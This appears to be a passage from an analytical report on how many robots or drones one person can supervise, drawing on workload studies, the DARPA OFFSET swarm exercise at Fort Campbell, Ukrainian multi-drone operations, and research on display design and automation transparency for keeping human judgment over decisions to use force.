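The M/M/1 model is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that robots keep raising new decisions while old ones wait. If each robot instead stops until it gets an answer, the average wait with twelve robots is only about 75 seconds. Sycara and Lewis consider this second type of model more realistic. That seems right for a ground robot stuck in a doorway, but a drone circling over a busy street will keep raising new decisions while it waits.

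Both versions assume that the robots' decisions are unrelated, which is optimistic because members of a team often see the same event. If five drones report the same convoy, the supervisor gets five decisions at once, and the last one waits three minutes even if the supervisor had no other work.

A supervisor whose average workload is low can still face several alerts at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, measured how long single robots ran and how long a person spent helping them. From this it calculates that ten robots would keep one person busy 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages do not limit the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

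Software can reorder a queue. In simulated search-and-rescue missions that Sycara and Lewis describe, putting the quickest repairs first worked better on several measures than handling them in order of arrival. But this rule would be ill-suited to decisions about force, because the hardest cases would wait longest.

### Where "four to five" and "twelve" come from

Researchers who study drone supervision often repeat two figures, four to five aircraft per person and twelve per person. Both appear in a comparison of earlier simulations in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007).

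The figure of four to five comes from studies in which the aircraft flew themselves and had some help with navigation, while software proposed mission actions that a person had to approve. The figure of twelve comes from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles that did all their own flying and navigation, so the person stepped in only to change their goals. One reason a person could supervise twelve is that fast missiles on a one-way trip have little time or fuel for anything else, which left the person few decisions to make.

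Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned levels of automation to the studies afterwards and did not claim to have found a maximum. In most of the studies, experts had simply judged that performance was acceptable. The researchers also report a model that penalised fuel use, delays and missed targets. In that model, the best number was between two and four aircraft, and performance became much worse beyond about five. A person can therefore cope with more aircraft than the number at which the mission goes best. All of these figures are nearly 20 years old and describe the software of that time.

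Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested the predictive power of fan-out formulas in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Twelve people, most of them students, sent teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. The maze blew up after eight minutes, destroying any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for studying a sensor image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

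The number of objects rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Losses were clearly higher with six or eight robots than with two or four. The best team size was therefore four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. People became worse at picking the robot that most needed help as teams grew.

None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried predicted this result consistently. The basic formula gave a higher fan-out when it used measurements from larger teams, because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots had time to keep interrupting them to adjust their routes, while people with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. Adding waiting time to the formula made the predictions steadier, but too low. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the supervisor is, which is a serious problem for fan-out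 because an engineer can't measure it with two robots and use it to plan for eight.

Even the experienced military drone operators studied in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) could supervise only a limited number of aircraft. In one study, five reservists used a paper list to check the health of five simulated aircraft. Each aircraft took five minutes, and the reservists couldn't imagine adding a sixth. With a new display that showed all the aircraft at once and marked abnormal values, the check took two minutes per aircraft, even with ten aircraft. Eventually one operator could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft, but operators who also had to run the missions and cameras could manage no more than three.

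### Newer figures

More recent results come mostly from civilian work. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) tested pilots who oversee delivery drones for the company Wing. The researchers varied the number of drones in the air and of launch sites, and added unexpected events. The pilots kept good to very good situational awareness throughout, and the evaluation concludes that this debunks the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

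That conclusion is too broad, because the result is good evidence only for reliable drones making separate, routine deliveries. The pilots looked most at a display of surrounding air traffic, and the effort of watching traffic is closer to constant than to proportional to the number of drones. The pilots also did not have to assess what each drone had found.

*HELP* (2026) describes two people supervising twelve robots that are learning tasks. One walks among the robots, watches them and resets them, while the other takes control remotely when a robot gets into trouble. That is six robots per person, but a mistake in this setting usually costs a reset. (A later section deals with sharing supervision among several people.)

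Fan-out remains in use. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, cites it as the way researchers estimate how many drones one person can control. It cites Olsen and Wood's version, from *Fan-out*, which uses the time a robot stays active instead of neglect time.

### Workload and changes in swarm size

Workload is the mental and physical demand on a person at a given moment, relative to what that person can handle, so two equally busy supervisors may not be under equal strain. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a paper on a flight simulator for workload research, links high workload to errors and accidents, and low workload to frustration and inattention.

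The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate it on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The ratings are useful for comparing two displays in a laboratory, but they come too late to show that a supervisor is overloaded during the task, so researchers also experiment with heart rate, pupil size and brain signals. They also give people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, while they guide a robot. The fewer sums people finish, the more attention guiding the robot takes.

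Most experiments keep the number of robots fixed throughout a task, although real teams lose members and receive new ones. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect the person watching. In two studies, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

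In the first study, 16 people watched clips of a swarm of 4 to 20 drones, and its size changed by at most two drones from one clip to the next. Compared with when the size had not changed, people generally rated their workload the same or higher after a decrease and the same or lower after an increase. So twelve drones tended to feel harder after a clip of fourteen than after a clip of ten, though accuracy hardly changed.

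The second study, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by 4 to 16 at a time. The pattern in workload still appeared with changes of four but not with larger ones. With changes of eight or more, accuracy got worse after increases and better after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think a big change makes people start afresh. They suggest that designers add drones in small steps and use large changes to "shock" a supervisor out of leftover strain.

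I doubt the second suggestion would help anyone who supervises weapons, given how large increases affected accuracy. The experiment also differed greatly from a real mission. The participants were members of the public, they gave no orders to drones, and Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most such monitoring. The experiment does suggest that losing a drone may not reduce a supervisor's strain. In a team, where the loss also creates work, the strain could well increase.

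### Why there is no universal number

The results above range from two to 15 robots per person, and the next section describes a field exercise with more than a hundred. These numbers are compatible because "supervise" meant something different each time.

According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, the number of robots one person can supervise depends on the level of automation, the decision aids, the operator's experience, and the mission's complexity, pace and criticality. Comparing numbers across studies is therefore often inaccurate, the paper warns. A robot's neglect time also depends on the threshold for acceptable performance. It may be hours for a drone that counts as acceptable until it crashes, but if the drone must pass over every street every 10 minutes, its neglect time ends as soon as it falls behind.

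The number of robots one person can supervise varies with the situation, even for a single team. Twelve drones may need almost no attention over an empty field but overwhelm their supervisor when they reach a town. A staffing plan based on the average workload will leave too few supervisors for the town, where most of the civilians are.

### Decisions to use force

For armed robots, the number of decisions per hour is more informative than the number of robots. In the queue example, eight robots require 48 decisions an hour, but one robot over a crowded market could require as many.

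These formulas don't measure how well the supervisor judges each decision, and they give better results when the supervisor spends less time on it. If the supervisor of twenty robots cuts each decision from 45 seconds to 20, the robots take up 67 percent of the supervisor's time and the average wait falls to 40 seconds, so the supervisor no longer counts as overloaded. Fan-out also rises as decisions get shorter. With a neglect time of 600 seconds, someone who takes 45 seconds per decision has a fan-out of about 14, while someone who approves everything after five seconds has a fan-out of 121. Roff and Moyes would say that the second person isn't meaningfully in control of any of those robots.

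Some evidence suggests that people come to accept software's proposals automatically. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a study in which software proposed plans for four, six or eight simulated combat aircraft, and an operator accepted or rejected them. The operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and with more automation they attacked more things that were not targets. The designers settled on four aircraft.

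Experiments on navigation and search rarely detect this problem because of how they measure performance. In the maze, a bad decision meant losing an object or a robot. A drone that searches the wrong street can go back, and the supervisor will probably discover the mistake, but nobody can undo an engagement, and a supervisor who wrongly approves one may never find out. A better test would plant false targets among the real ones and count how many the supervisor rejects as the decisions come faster. It would also have to count the real threats the supervisor wrongly rejects, since otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

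Some decisions also take longer than others to make well. Most may take 45 seconds, but some depend on a fact that isn't on the screen, as the Tornado's identity did. If one decision in ten takes four minutes because the supervisor has to call a neighbouring unit, the average rises from 45 seconds to 64.5. Eight robots then keep the supervisor busy 86 percent of the time instead of 60. With ten robots, the supervisor can't keep up without skipping some of the calls.

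## What have field exercises and wartime use shown?

Most experiments on how many robots one person can supervise use simulated robots and last a few minutes. In November 2021, engineers at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, had one person direct dozens of real drones and ground robots through a mock town, in shifts of up to three and a half hours. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, but their measurements support a narrower answer.

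### The robots and the mock town

The exercise was the last in OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA had two teams build large groups of small robots for missions in cities. The company Raytheon BBN led one of these teams, CCAST, whose members included Adams, Hamell and Walker. Its robots were cheap commercial models. The drones cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each and the wheeled robots about $3,600. CCAST had planned to bring at least 250 robots, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), but ended up with 139 drones and 44 ground robots.

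The team also added simulated vehicles, which moved through a digital copy of the town. The person in charge gave them orders in the same way as the real ones and saw them on the same display, where a dashed box marked them as simulated.

This mixture makes the "100" in the title hard to interpret. On 16 November, one person had 91 physical robots, and 74 of them set off in the first 35 minutes. The number of different vehicles in use reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The next day 118 physical robots were due to go out, but the radio network failed, and the more than 100 vehicles at work that afternoon were all simulated. On the final day 140 physical robots were ready, but two people shared command. So one person never directed 100 physical robots at once in any of the shifts with workload data. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+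 Robots, Study Finds* mentions up to 250 vehicles operating simultaneously. The fleet had 183 physical robots, so at least 67 of those vehicles must have been simulated.

Simulated vehicles also carry out every order and never get in each other's way, whereas the real drones and ground robots often blocked one another around the launch area. The software usually resolved this, but when it didn't, the person in charge had to nudge the robots free or give them new orders.

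Printed square codes, similar to QR codes, stood in for what the robots had to find. When a robot's camera read a code, software looked up whether it represented a hostile fighter, a non-combatant, an explosive device or a piece of intelligence. Some codes had a Bluetooth beacon. A robot that came close enough could "neutralise" a hostile, unless the hostile neutralised the robot first. A neutralised drone flew back to the launch area, and a neutralised ground robot drove to a "medic" that revived it.

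### One commander and a dispatcher

The person in charge, whom CCAST called the swarm commander, stood in an upstairs room wearing a virtual-reality headset and could not see the robots outside. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge or shrink with hand controllers. Pointing at a robot's symbol brought up its battery level, radio link, equipment, current task and planned route. One side panel listed the tasks under way and another listed hazards. Sounds marked important events such as the loss of a robot, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

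The commander mostly called plays, which are named group behaviours such as "surveil this building" (the CCAST team called them tactics). A central program, the dispatcher, then picked nearby robots with the right equipment and sent each its instructions over an LTE network, the kind mobile phones use. The robots planned their own routes, and drones replaced one another when their batteries ran low, after only 10 to 20 minutes. Because the dispatcher assigned most of the work, CCAST's "swarm" was a robot team with a central planner.

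Much of a mission followed a plan that the team had written and tested in simulation beforehand. Each phase of the plan began only when the commander signalled. The robots usually surveyed the buildings first, then used what they had found to locate a "high-value target", and finally secured it. One signal could send out dozens of robots. One commander said that this took little work but caused a lot of anxiety, because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". The commander couldn't change the plan from inside the headset, so he or she had to call new plays by hand when anything unexpected happened.

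### How the team estimated workload

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's cognitive, auditory, speech and physical workload, and combined the four estimates into one figure every five seconds.

A fifth component, visual workload, requires an eye tracker, and the team's eye tracker could not be worn with the headset. The team therefore filled in an average from a computer model of one person supervising one large drone. It did the same for speech when the microphone data were missing. The calculation was:

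workload = 100 × (estimated components + model averages for missing components) / 70.4

The highest workload in the computer model was 70.4, and 60 or more counted as overload. Both this threshold and the neural networks that interpreted the sensor readings came from earlier laboratory work in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2 percent, though it works out to 3.1 percent. At five seconds per estimate, that is about 31 minutes out of 17 hours.

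The same paper also says the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are accurate, because the overload came in bursts. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, which visitors invited by DARPA watched, 70 of 432 estimates (16 percent) were in overload. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders were over the threshold "just for a few minutes at a time". The longest stretch of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

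A few minutes is a long time for someone supervising weapons. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had about one minute to decide. An average over 17 hours doesn't show whether a commander would have had attention to spare in the minute it was needed.

The share in overload is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. The estimates averaged 54.9 during those 35 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5.0. If the true values were five points higher throughout, and roughly normally distributed, the share in overload would be about 49 percent instead of 16. If they were five points lower, it would be about 2 percent.

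The workload estimates may have erred in both directions. A fixed average for visual workload cannot rise when the display becomes crowded, so the estimates may have been too low at the busiest moments. One of the two commanders rated vision as the largest part of the job. Stress also raises heart rate, which can wrongly register as physical effort in the software. At 10:43 on 16 November, physical workload was the highest of the four estimated components, at 63, although the commander was standing in a room moving two hand controllers. Adams and colleagues attributed this to stress and fatigue.

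An experimenter also asked the commanders about every ten minutes to rate their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7. On a scale up to 100, their workload ratings averaged 33, compared with about 47 for the sensor-based estimates. But the ratings are least useful for studying high workload, where they matter most. On 17 November, the experimenter was distracted and missed the only scheduled question that coincided with a high estimate, and the longest overload of the exercise began four minutes later.

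### What caused the overload

If the number of robots were the main cause of overload, the largest groups should have produced the most of it. They didn't, as a few of the shifts in Adams and colleagues' data show:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Commanders | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 1 | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | Up to 93 physical, plus simulated ones | 1 | 0.5% |
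| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 physical, later 30 simulated | 1 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 125 simulated, later 81 physical and 30 simulated | 1 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 2 (one measured) | 0% |

The highest rate of overload came with only 26 vehicles, all simulated, on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room. The microphone data were missing that day, so the figure is less reliable than some of the others. Still, the same commander had almost no overload three days later with far more robots.

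The accounts of individual shifts suggest better explanations. On 16 November, the longest overload came while the commander was trying to find out how many robots were still active or neutralised and which drones needed new batteries. On 17 November, it came while the network was failing and orders to 30 simulated vehicles weren't getting through. In both cases the commander had to work out the state of the group or the equipment, a task that the standard fan-out formulas don't measure when robots work normally.

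Choosing robots by hand was another burden. One commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose. In an early shift, it assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks without distinction. The team told the commander to launch only simulated drones from the staging area, where a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing among the real ones. The commander had to check the vehicles one by one and had no attention left for the rest of the mission. When this kind of automation fails, the commander has to give one order per robot instead of one per group, and a previously manageable group becomes too large to manage.

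Other people also added to the work. One commander complained about a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. The other said that talking to people outside the headset added some work, but not much apart from having to turn away from the display and back.

### What the "Yes" leaves out

Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not situational awareness or the quality of the commanders' decisions. They could have tested awareness by freezing the display at random moments and asking the commanders which robots were out of contact, which building nobody had searched, or what the group would do next.

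One commander recalled a network failure during which the displayed positions fell at least half a minute behind. The commanders kept giving orders although they knew that both the display and the dispatcher's information were inaccurate. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A person can work from outdated information without being overloaded, since a frozen map may demand less attention than a live one.

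Once a camera had read a code, the lookup table supplied the right answer, so a commander never faced the hardest decision, whether a "hostile" was really a farmer with a spade. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make mistakes and that handling them could increase workload. The commander also couldn't easily have checked a target by eye. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and radio capacity was limited. Inside buildings, the robots had no radio contact at all.

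The evidence on mission results is also limited. The paper reports that the commanders completed their missions successfully but gives no scores, such as how many codes the robots found or missed. On the visitors' day, the team aimed to launch every working robot at once and keep activity high for half an hour, which is a good test of launching robots but a weak test of supervising them. On the final day, a commander called plays to send five drones against a target that required several robots at once, but only one took off.

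Both commanders had been developing the system since October 2017 and used the headset interface for three to eight hours a week. Using experts made sense, since a beginner could have damaged expensive equipment or hurt someone. But the result shows what two experts could do with a tool they had helped build, whereas an army would have to train ordinary soldiers. The evaluation also came from inside the project, and Adams had led development of the workload software since 2008.

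The "single human" in the paper's title is the commander, the one person who entered the orders. Other team members ran the dispatcher, watched for accidents, swapped batteries and walked through the launch area with the device that revived drones. Sometimes someone else decided which play to call and told the commander, for example, to surveil a certain building in the north-west corner.

The other OFFSET team openly divided the work among people with different roles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes its system, RISE, as having commanders who follow the situation, operators who call plays and engineers who monitor the health of individual robots. RISE also used a central program to assign tasks, partly so that people would know which robots were going to take on a job and when. Its display marked a robot as out of contact after seven seconds without a signal,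 so that people would not mistake its last known position for its current one.

Adams and colleagues were the first to document that one trained person can launch, assign and recall dozens of physical robots in a built-up area, for hours and in bad weather, if software does most of the assigning. This is a substantial engineering result, but it leaves open whether the same person could supervise decisions to use force.

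### Cargo drones and bombers in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, the best-sourced accounts describe much smaller groups and more hands-on control.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine names the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, the "Da Vinci Wolves", as one of the first units to regularly use its multi-drone control, in which an operator steers each cargo drone by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry reports that the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month.

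That is a first-hand report of routine use, but it comes from an organisation that wants to expand the technology. The ministry doesn't give the number of deliveries before and after, drones per operator or drones lost. Deliveries could also have doubled because the battalion received more drones.

The way the work is divided makes a large gain plausible, though. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone flies itself to its destination in 30 minutes, needs three minutes of manual flying there and flies itself back in 30 minutes. It needs a person for three minutes in 63, so in theory one operator could handle 21 drones if staggered takeoffs kept any two from needing manual flying at the same time. But if wind delays one drone by three minutes, it arrives together with the next, and one of them has to wait near the front line. A careful unit would therefore run far fewer than 21.

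Armed drones have been used in much the same way. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, citing the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, reports that a unit called Lasar's Group assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot. Software handles the route, which can take more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike.

This is the clearest account of one person running several armed aircraft in the war, although it is second-hand and does not include error rates. The software handles the journey, but a pilot still attends to each strike, one aircraft at a time. A few minutes on a camera feed may or may not give the pilot enough time and information to judge the target. The pilot also has not watched the approach, so has to work out what is happening from scratch each time.

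### Groups that coordinate their own strikes

*Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than 100 times. The officer usually flew three drones together and said that other units had flown as many as eight. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, and later used it against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

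Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the Journal's description of how the operator and the drones share the work. An operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. One drone scouts and maps a route for the others. Software then determines which drone releases its bombs, and when.

It is unclear from this description when the operator gives the command to engage. If the operator sees the position before giving the command, a person has approved the target and software has only arranged the timing. If the operator gives the command in advance, and it applies to whatever the scout identifies, the group selects its own target and is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. For assessing human control, when the operator gives the command matters much more than whether there were three drones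 or eight.

Each person also handles fewer drones than the word "swarm" suggests. According to Swarmer, its software reduces the crew from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and a drone operator). For the usual three drones, that is still one person per drone, and even with eight drones there are fewer than three per person. The saving comes mainly from needing fewer specialists for each drone.

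Cherevko also reports that the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. This kept people from knowing what the group was doing, as CCAST's network problems did, although the causes may have been different.

Observers disagree about how common such operations are. DroneXL (2025) cites military analysts who consider them the first documented cases of swarm technology in routine combat use. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that some specialist outlets described the technology as still in testing, or cited only isolated uses. Part of the disagreement is over the word "swarm", which Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls one of the most overused of the war because people routinely apply it to mass attacks by Russia's Shahed drones. A large number of drones doesn't mean that one person supervises them or that they coordinate with each other.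 For example, Ukraine used 117 drones against Russian airfields in June 2025, according to CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age*, but that number isn't evidence of either.

### Claims from manufacturers

Swarmer reports far higher numbers than the officer. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the company's software. Reaching that total would take 700 units as active as the officer's, so the company is probably counting something broader than coordinated strikes, such as every flight on which the software was running. Kupriienko also said that the company had tested groups of up to 25 drones and was preparing a test with 100. Such tests show that the drones can fly together, but they leave open whether anyone can supervise them under fire.

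In 2026 Swarmer told Kryzhanivska, who writes the newsletter *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, that it aimed to replace all drone operators. Kryzhanivska (2026) saw clear progress but found nobody willing to predict when the shift would be complete. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, has noted that drones with machine learning still generally need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

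Another maker, the Israeli company Aeronautics, says it has shown one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. Newsroom America, citing the Pentagon, quotes a navy officer working on the Pentagon's orchestrator software as saying that the programme is building capabilities that "cut operator workload". The officer was describing an aim, and showing that the software achieves it would require the kind of measurement that CCAST attempted at Fort Campbell.

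Claims about reconnaissance are easier to believe, because observing from a distance tolerates more mistakes. The chief executive of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering told Oboronka that reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy. With the company's modules, a small drone flies to an observation point, stays for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. One pilot can therefore run several drones, but can still watch only one video feed closely at a time.

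Ground robots are further behind. Because front-line tracks are cratered and unmarked, the Ukrainian maker DevDroid lets its robots drive themselves only across short stretches without a radio link, and then an operator takes over again. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade, warned against adding autonomy for its own sake. He said that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots, for example, creates technical problems and needs more people.

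## How should a display keep one person aware of a whole group?

At Fort Campbell, the longest periods of overload came while a commander was trying to work out the state of the group or its equipment. A good display should let the commander do this quickly. With a dozen or more robots, though, the designer has to decide what to leave out, because showing every robot in full overloads the supervisor and a summary can hide a robot that needs attention.

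### An average that hides the armed drone

Suppose a supervisor watches eleven unarmed scouts and one armed drone. Each follows a vehicle, and its software reports how confident it is that it has identified the vehicle correctly. The scouts each report 96.5 percent. The armed drone reports 55 percent, little better than a coin toss. The group average is:

(11 × 96.5 + 55) / 12 = 93 percent

A supervisor who sees "group confidence: 93%" can't tell that one armed drone has low confidence. An alarm set to sound when the average drops below 90 percent would stay silent until that drone's own figure fell below 18.5 percent. In a group of 100 with the same doubtful drone, the average would be 96.1 percent, so the problem is even harder to see in a larger group.

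But if the confidence figures are accurate, the armed drone accounts for more than half of the expected errors. It contributes 0.45, while the eleven scouts together contribute 0.385 (11 × 0.035).

Showing the lowest figure instead of the average would work in this example but not in general. In a large group, some scout is nearly always viewing a vehicle through trees, and its low figure would hide the armed drone's.

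The opposite design gives each drone its own panel. If each panel shows a camera picture, position, battery level, radio link, task and confidence, a supervisor of twelve drones has 72 items to check. At two seconds per item, one round takes almost two and a half minutes. According to *FleetScape*, many existing interfaces also split this information between camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. The supervisor then has to keep matching one view to another in their head.

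### Ways to summarise without hiding the exception

Grouping robots by task mainly helps with perception, the first level of situational awareness. The supervisor sees a few groups instead of twelve symbols, and the armed drone's 55 percent appears separately because no other drone has its job. Grouping by area would work less well. If the armed drone shared the northern sector with three scouts, the northern average would be 86 percent, which would hide the armed drone's low figure.

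A heat map colours the ground instead of the robots, for example by the time since a drone last passed overhead. This helps the operator understand the overall situation. In the search for the rocket launcher, Scout 4's two sectors would slowly turn red even though the task list still showed both as assigned. But a heat map shows little about any single drone.

With detail on demand, the supervisor sees a summary and clicks on a robot for more. This also helps the supervisor understand, provided they click. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use the option to see more detail. Students decided which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was wrong in one mission out of five. The students could open an extra display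 showing how the software had reached its recommendation.

In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, they did so in 39 and 43 percent of missions. In the first experiment they chose it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate with the choice than with a fixed display. A supervisor with the same habits would look closely at a blurred picture but not at an armed drone whose target seemed obvious.

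Alerts also help with perception by directing attention to a robot that needs it. Marking abnormal values helped drone reservists check their aircraft faster, but larger groups produce more alerts. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which most operators found one screen layout less convenient because the drones raised so many alerts.

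A display can rank alerts by consequence, multiplying the chance that something is wrong by the harm it would do. The armed drone's doubtful target then ranks above a scout's low battery, even if the battery alert arrived first. But the estimate of that chance usually comes from the same software that may be wrong. If the armed drone's software mistook a bus for the launcher with 99 percent confidence, the alert would fall to the bottom of the list. An imminent engagement should therefore rank high regardless of the software's confidence.

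A supervisor needs to see the group's plan to anticipate what comes next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory publication, describes a prototype that draws proposed routes as dashed lines and makes them solid once the operator confirms them. Another design it discusses shows fuel as a row of blocks, and a plan that would use up the reserve crosses a red line. For an armed drone, the most useful part of the plan to show would be the event that triggers its next step, such as a second identification.

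Displays of uncertainty help with understanding and anticipation. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics over bare probabilities, which people misread. A rise from 95 to 99 percent looks slight, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They also advise showing military users the chance of success instead of failure, because a focus on losses pushes people towards gambles. That advice is questionable for a supervisor whose job is to catch errors. "93 percent confident" and "wrong about one vehicle in 14" mean the same thing, but the second is more likely to prompt a check.

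The display should distinguish old data from current data. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and stopped reporting 30 seconds ago may be anywhere within 450 metres of its last reported position. Fading its symbol lets the supervisor perceive that the position is old, and a circle around it whose radius grows by 15 metres per second helps them understand how far the drone may have travelled.

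Showing the age of the data may not be enough. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy while software recommended route changes. People accepted bad advice less often when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the software also gave the time of the report, the improvement was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because people couldn't tell how useful an hour-old report was.

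### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Chen and colleagues' model of transparency has a level for each of these, parallel to the levels of situational awareness. The first level covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second adds its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as fuel or terrain. The third adds the outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty of the prediction.

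When Scout 3 lost contact during the search for the launcher, a display limited to the first level would have shown that Scout 4 now had two sectors. The second level would have added that Scout 3 was out of contact and that Scout 4 was the best-placed replacement. The third would have shown that each street would now get a pass only every 20 minutes, and that an armed drone would set off after the next identification. The supervisor most needed to know that Scout 4's "identification" started from the label Scout 3 had shared, which the second level could also have shown.

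The model is meant to help people accept a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, not to increase their trust. Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to make people trust an unreliable system less.

They also suggest that a person short of time may need to see only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this. Leaving out the reasoning would be risky with armed robots, because the person could not otherwise see that a label had been copied.

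Some groups have little reasoning to display. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) want it to be a core design principle that highly autonomous systems show their rationale and confidence. But they conclude that constant supervision doesn't suit a swarm whose behaviour emerges from local interactions, although people can still set its limits beforehand or review its actions afterwards. They base this on other researchers' work and didn't test it themselves.

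### Does transparency help people catch wrong advice?

The best-known experiment on the model is Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and software offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight, because of facts such as the commander's intent that the software had not taken into account. Each participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Bhaskara gives the results, from which the figures for the plan alone follow:

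| Information shown | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

People accepted almost half of the wrong advice when the display showed only the plan, and about a fifth when it showed everything. Response time and workload did not increase.

Later experiments have confirmed only part of this. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles within 25 seconds each time. The software's recommendation was wrong in a quarter of the missions. With more transparency, the students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

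The same experiment showed about half of the students one of two confidence labels with the software's advice: "highly confident" (90 percent) or "somewhat confident" (60 percent). The labels brought no overall benefit. When the software was somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and they took longer. Showing that the armed drone is 55 percent confident may therefore make a supervisor more cautious without making them better at telling whether its target is wrong.

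Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the results of six experiments on this sort of task, including two of their own. Higher transparency helped people accept correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software. One 2021 experiment, which the 2024 paper cites, found that people rejected less of the wrong advice when transparency was higher.

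In the first of the 2025 experiments, acceptance of correct advice rose from 88 to 92 percent. For every 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, that means people accepted about three more good ones. They did not accept fewer bad ones, which is a serious limitation for weapons because the purpose of a veto is to stop bad recommendations.

The result may differ from Mercado's because of how often the software was wrong. People who see three errors in eight missions have good reason to check. The 2024 paper describes a 2023 experiment in which people were told before each block of missions how reliable the software was. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Armies will presumably field only software that is usually right, so their supervisors will work in the conditions where transparency has helped least.

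Transparency doesn't seem to make up for a shortage of time either. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, and the 2025 paper summarises the evidence as showing that transparency doesn't compensate for high time pressure or for having other tasks.

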